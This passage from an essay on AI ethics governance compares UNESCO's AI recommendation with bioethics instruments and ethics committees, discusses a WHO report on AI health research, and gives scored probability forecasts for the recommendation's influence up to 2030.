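- Medicine has tested ways of turning principles into decisions, such as ethics committees and professional boards. Most of the methods proposed for AI have had their trials in universities, not companies.
- A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise. A software engineer who is expelled from a professional association can usually keep working.

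He also cites research on codes of ethics. One study found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the daily decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis across professions found that simply having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, and that codes made a difference only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. These results fit the history of UNESCO's declarations well.

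Medicine had all four advantages on Mittelstadt's list, which helps to explain why the Declaration of Helsinki succeeded. But most researchers still worked from texts other than UNESCO's, so a text adopted by states can fail even in a profession with all four. A field also doesn't need all four to succeed. Genome scientists had no licence to lose and no patients to put first, yet they released their data daily because their funders insisted. Accountability seems to matter more than the other three advantages, and it can come from outside the profession.

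A later paper, *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), accepts the comparison with medicine and asks how principles can become robust governance if there is nobody "on whom" to impose them. Legislators have since partly answered this in the EU act and California's SB-53, which put duties on companies rather than individual developers. This fits Mittelstadt's proposal to move from professional ethics to the ethics of organisations. Mittelstadt also proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps beginning with facial recognition for the police, but that idea has made much less progress.

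Mittelstadt conceded that the approach based on principles could be deemed a success if AI ethics led to a unified regulatory framework with clear duties to users. The EU act goes some way towards this. Its preamble refers to ethics guidelines that a group of experts wrote for the European Commission in 2019, so principles did feed into binding law within about five years. But the Commission appointed the experts and later proposed the act itself, whereas UNESCO cannot put a bill before any parliament.

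### Health research, where AI has a gatekeeper

AI developers often do need permission in medicine. Researchers who want to test an AI tool on patients must apply to a research ethics committee, as they would with a drug. The WHO's report, launched in September 2026, examines how well this review works.

One of its cases is a study of 25 teenagers in treatment for depression and related disorders. Researchers planned to record the teenagers' voices so that a company could look for patterns that reveal the illness. The ethics committee asked who would own the resulting tool, what would happen to the recordings after the software was trained on them, and whether the software would retain data that could identify the teenagers. It also asked whether the company could use the results as it liked. UNESCO's ethical impact assessment covers some of the same ground, but it does not include an ethics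 committee's power to refuse a project.

The WHO found large gaps in the protection that ethics committees provide. A study that uses only anonymised public data may be exempt from review. A company can describe its research as product improvement and never submit it. Software for health insurers may involve no human participants, so no committee looks at it, even if it is biased against some patients. Committees also tend to see a project early, before anyone understands the risks.

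The report's most worrying example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An American electronic records company developed it from its own patient records. Independent researchers found that the tool missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert for nearly one in five of all hospital patients. The company disputed the finding but later released a new version. By then, many American health systems were already using the tool.

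The WHO suggests that funders, journals, regulators and data access committees could fill some of the gaps. Data access committees, which decide who may use a collection of records, are the most promising for AI because they can refuse access to companies that need neither a grant nor a journal article. They have no such power over a company that already owns the records.

If bioethics is a guide, AI ethics will change practice first in places like hospitals, where somebody already has the power to say no. The wording that people follow there will probably not be UNESCO's. When the WHO gives examples of widely used research standards, it names the Declaration of Helsinki, the CIOMS guidelines and a protocol to the Oviedo Convention.

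### From a record to a forecast

A prediction that the recommendation "will be influential" is too vague to be proved wrong. A useful forecast starts from how often the event happened in a reference class, a set of similar past cases. The forecaster then adjusts that rate for differences named in advance, and states a probability, a date and the data that will settle the question.

Most of the error in predicting how many states will report on AI comes from the choice of which UNESCO text to use for comparison. About 4% of the people and bodies that received UNESCO's 2002 questionnaire on the genome declaration answered it, while about 40% of states reported on the open science recommendation. The open science recommendation is clearly the better comparison for AI because it carries the same reporting duty.

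The forecasts below run to the end of 2030. The probabilities are the author's own estimates.

| Forecast | Probability | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO publishes a figure showing that at least 78 states reported on the AI recommendation in the next round | 45% | UNESCO's summary of the reports, probably in 2029 |
| At least one country passes a new general AI law that names the recommendation or copies a distinctive sentence from it | 75% | A search of the laws and their preambles |
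| At least three countries do so | 25% | The same search |
| Most of today's national AI ethics bodies, in countries with a finished readiness report, publish an opinion or decision in 2029 or 2030 | 40% | A list of the bodies made now, then their publications |
| A public body reports that UNESCO's impact assessment led it to change or cancel an AI project | 45% | The published assessment and decision |
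| Fewer than 15% of AI developers say they know the recommendation's contents reasonably well | 85%, if anyone does the survey | A survey of at least 300 developers in several countries |

**Reporting.** If UNESCO keeps to the four-year interval it uses for its culture texts, the next round falls in 2029. The chance that at least 78 states report, one more than had reported on open science by June 2025, is perhaps 60%, because response rates for the culture texts have been rising and AI is a more prominent subject. UNESCO also has to publish the figure, which it does not seem to have done for the first round. If the chance of publication is 75%, the chance of both is 0.75 × 0.6 = 45%. If UNESCO published a first-round figure in 2027, it would be reasonable to raise the chance of publication to 90%, and the forecast to 54%.

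**New laws.** Two countries, Mexico and Chile, are known to have copied wording from the genome declaration. Dividing these two by the 70 countries that Baylis and her colleagues found to prohibit heritable editing gives a crude rate of about 3%. The true rate is probably higher, because nobody has checked the other countries' laws for borrowed phrases. The rate could also be higher for AI, because UNESCO is helping far more governments with AI than it did with genetics, although drafters can now copy the EU's AI Act instead.

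If 30 countries pass a general AI law by the end of 2030, and each law has a 2% chance of borrowing from UNESCO or citing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%. At 5% it is 79%, and at 10% it is 96%. The average of the three is 73%. For at least three laws, the average is 27%. A citation would count toward the forecast but would not show that UNESCO had influenced the law. Brazil's reference to the bioethics declaration, for example, gives the wrong date.

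**Ethics bodies.** In 2018, 87 of 146 national bioethics committees answered a survey, and 21 of them had made no recommendation to their government in the previous year. That leaves at most 66 known to have made one, which is 76% of those that replied but only 45% of those contacted. The collection of published opinions suggests a rate of about 40%, though it missed some languages. AI bodies have more money and attention than bioethics committees did. But governments readily merge or rename such bodies, so the forecast should count a successor with the same job as the same body. The list of bodies needs to be made now, because a list made in 2030 would leave out those that had disappeared.

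**Impact assessments.** UNESCO launched the questionnaire in December 2022, and there has been no public case of this kind in the four years since. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance of one in the next four years. It assumes that every possible yearly rate is equally likely at the start. After m years without an event, the chance of another n years without it is (m + 1)/(m + n + 1). With m and n both equal to four, this is 5/9, so the chance of at least one case is 4/9, or 44%. The pilots in 18 countries are a reason to raise this estimate, but public bodies often keep such results confidential, which is a reason to lower it by roughly the same amount.

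Probably fewer than 10% of AI developers know UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics reasonably well. Of the 53 people Langlois asked in Kenya and South Africa, 12 (23%) knew the UNESCO bioethics declarations that well, and most AI developers are further from policy than those people were. UNESCO also wrote the recommendation mainly for governments. The main risk to this forecast is that people claim to know documents they have never read, so the survey should include an invented UN declaration to measure how many do.

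In 2030 anyone can score these forecasts by squaring the difference between each probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The reporting forecast would score 0.30 if the event happened and 0.20 if it did not, while a person who said 50% every time would always score 0.25. Six results are too few to show whether a forecaster is good, but enough to identify someone who was confidently wrong about most of them.

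### What a drafter could change

Drafters can make some improvements without losing any state's support. If they want states to report, they should choose a recommendation, which automatically requires reports, and leave reporting out of the text, where negotiators could delete it as they did in 2005. They can also send the text to the ministry that buys or regulates AI as well as to the national UNESCO commission, and add a definition and a few model clauses that legislators can copy, as they copied the OECD's definition of AI. One or two unusual provisions would also help later assessors recognise the text's influence.

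Regular revision would keep a text up to date, as it has for the Declaration of Helsinki and the OECD principles. But some governments will object, as the FDA did to Helsinki's revisions. Drafters can reduce these objections by limiting revisions to a technical annex and leaving the principles unchanged.

Including specific bans in an agreement can lose it anywhere from no votes to about half. The AI recommendation rules out social scoring and mass surveillance, and no state voted against it. The UN's 2005 declaration on cloning, also non-binding, won only 84 of 191 possible votes, probably because several governments openly wanted to allow research cloning, while hardly any government will defend mass surveillance by that name. States may accept a ban without objection because they don't expect it to apply to them.

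Setting a deadline for a specific output, such as a safety framework or a law, improves an agreement more than most changes of wording, judging by the rush of companies publishing safety frameworks just before the Paris summit. It is hard to say how many companies declined to sign because of that deadline, since the organisers approached only a small number. A deadline would probably cause a moderate drop in the number of states that sign, because a government that has promised a law by 2028 can publicly fail to deliver it.

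The most valuable change is to give somebody the power to refuse, but it is also likely to put off the most signatories. The nearest example is the September 2026 declaration on AI in schools. Panamá América counted ministers from 25 countries among its signatories, about 13% of UNESCO's membership, even though the declaration lets each minister decide what to refuse. The number is low partly because this was a meeting of ministers and not a vote of the General Conference. A drafter could keep more signatories by limiting the clause to governments' own purchases, so that no public body could pay for an AI system until it had published a satisfactory impact assessment. Such a clause would not restrict private buyers or require a new regulator, though it would delay some projects that ministers want.

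The drafter can also split the text in two. All states adopt the general principles, and those that are willing sign an annex with the purchasing rule, a date and a duty to publish the assessments. The Council of Europe did something similar when it put its cloning ban in a separate protocol, which about half its members ratified. Governments may point to the principles and ignore the annex, but the list of signatories would at least show which ones had done so. Even if only 40 countries signed, the annex would probably change more than another declaration by 193, because companies that wanted to sell to those 40 governments would have to produce the assessments.
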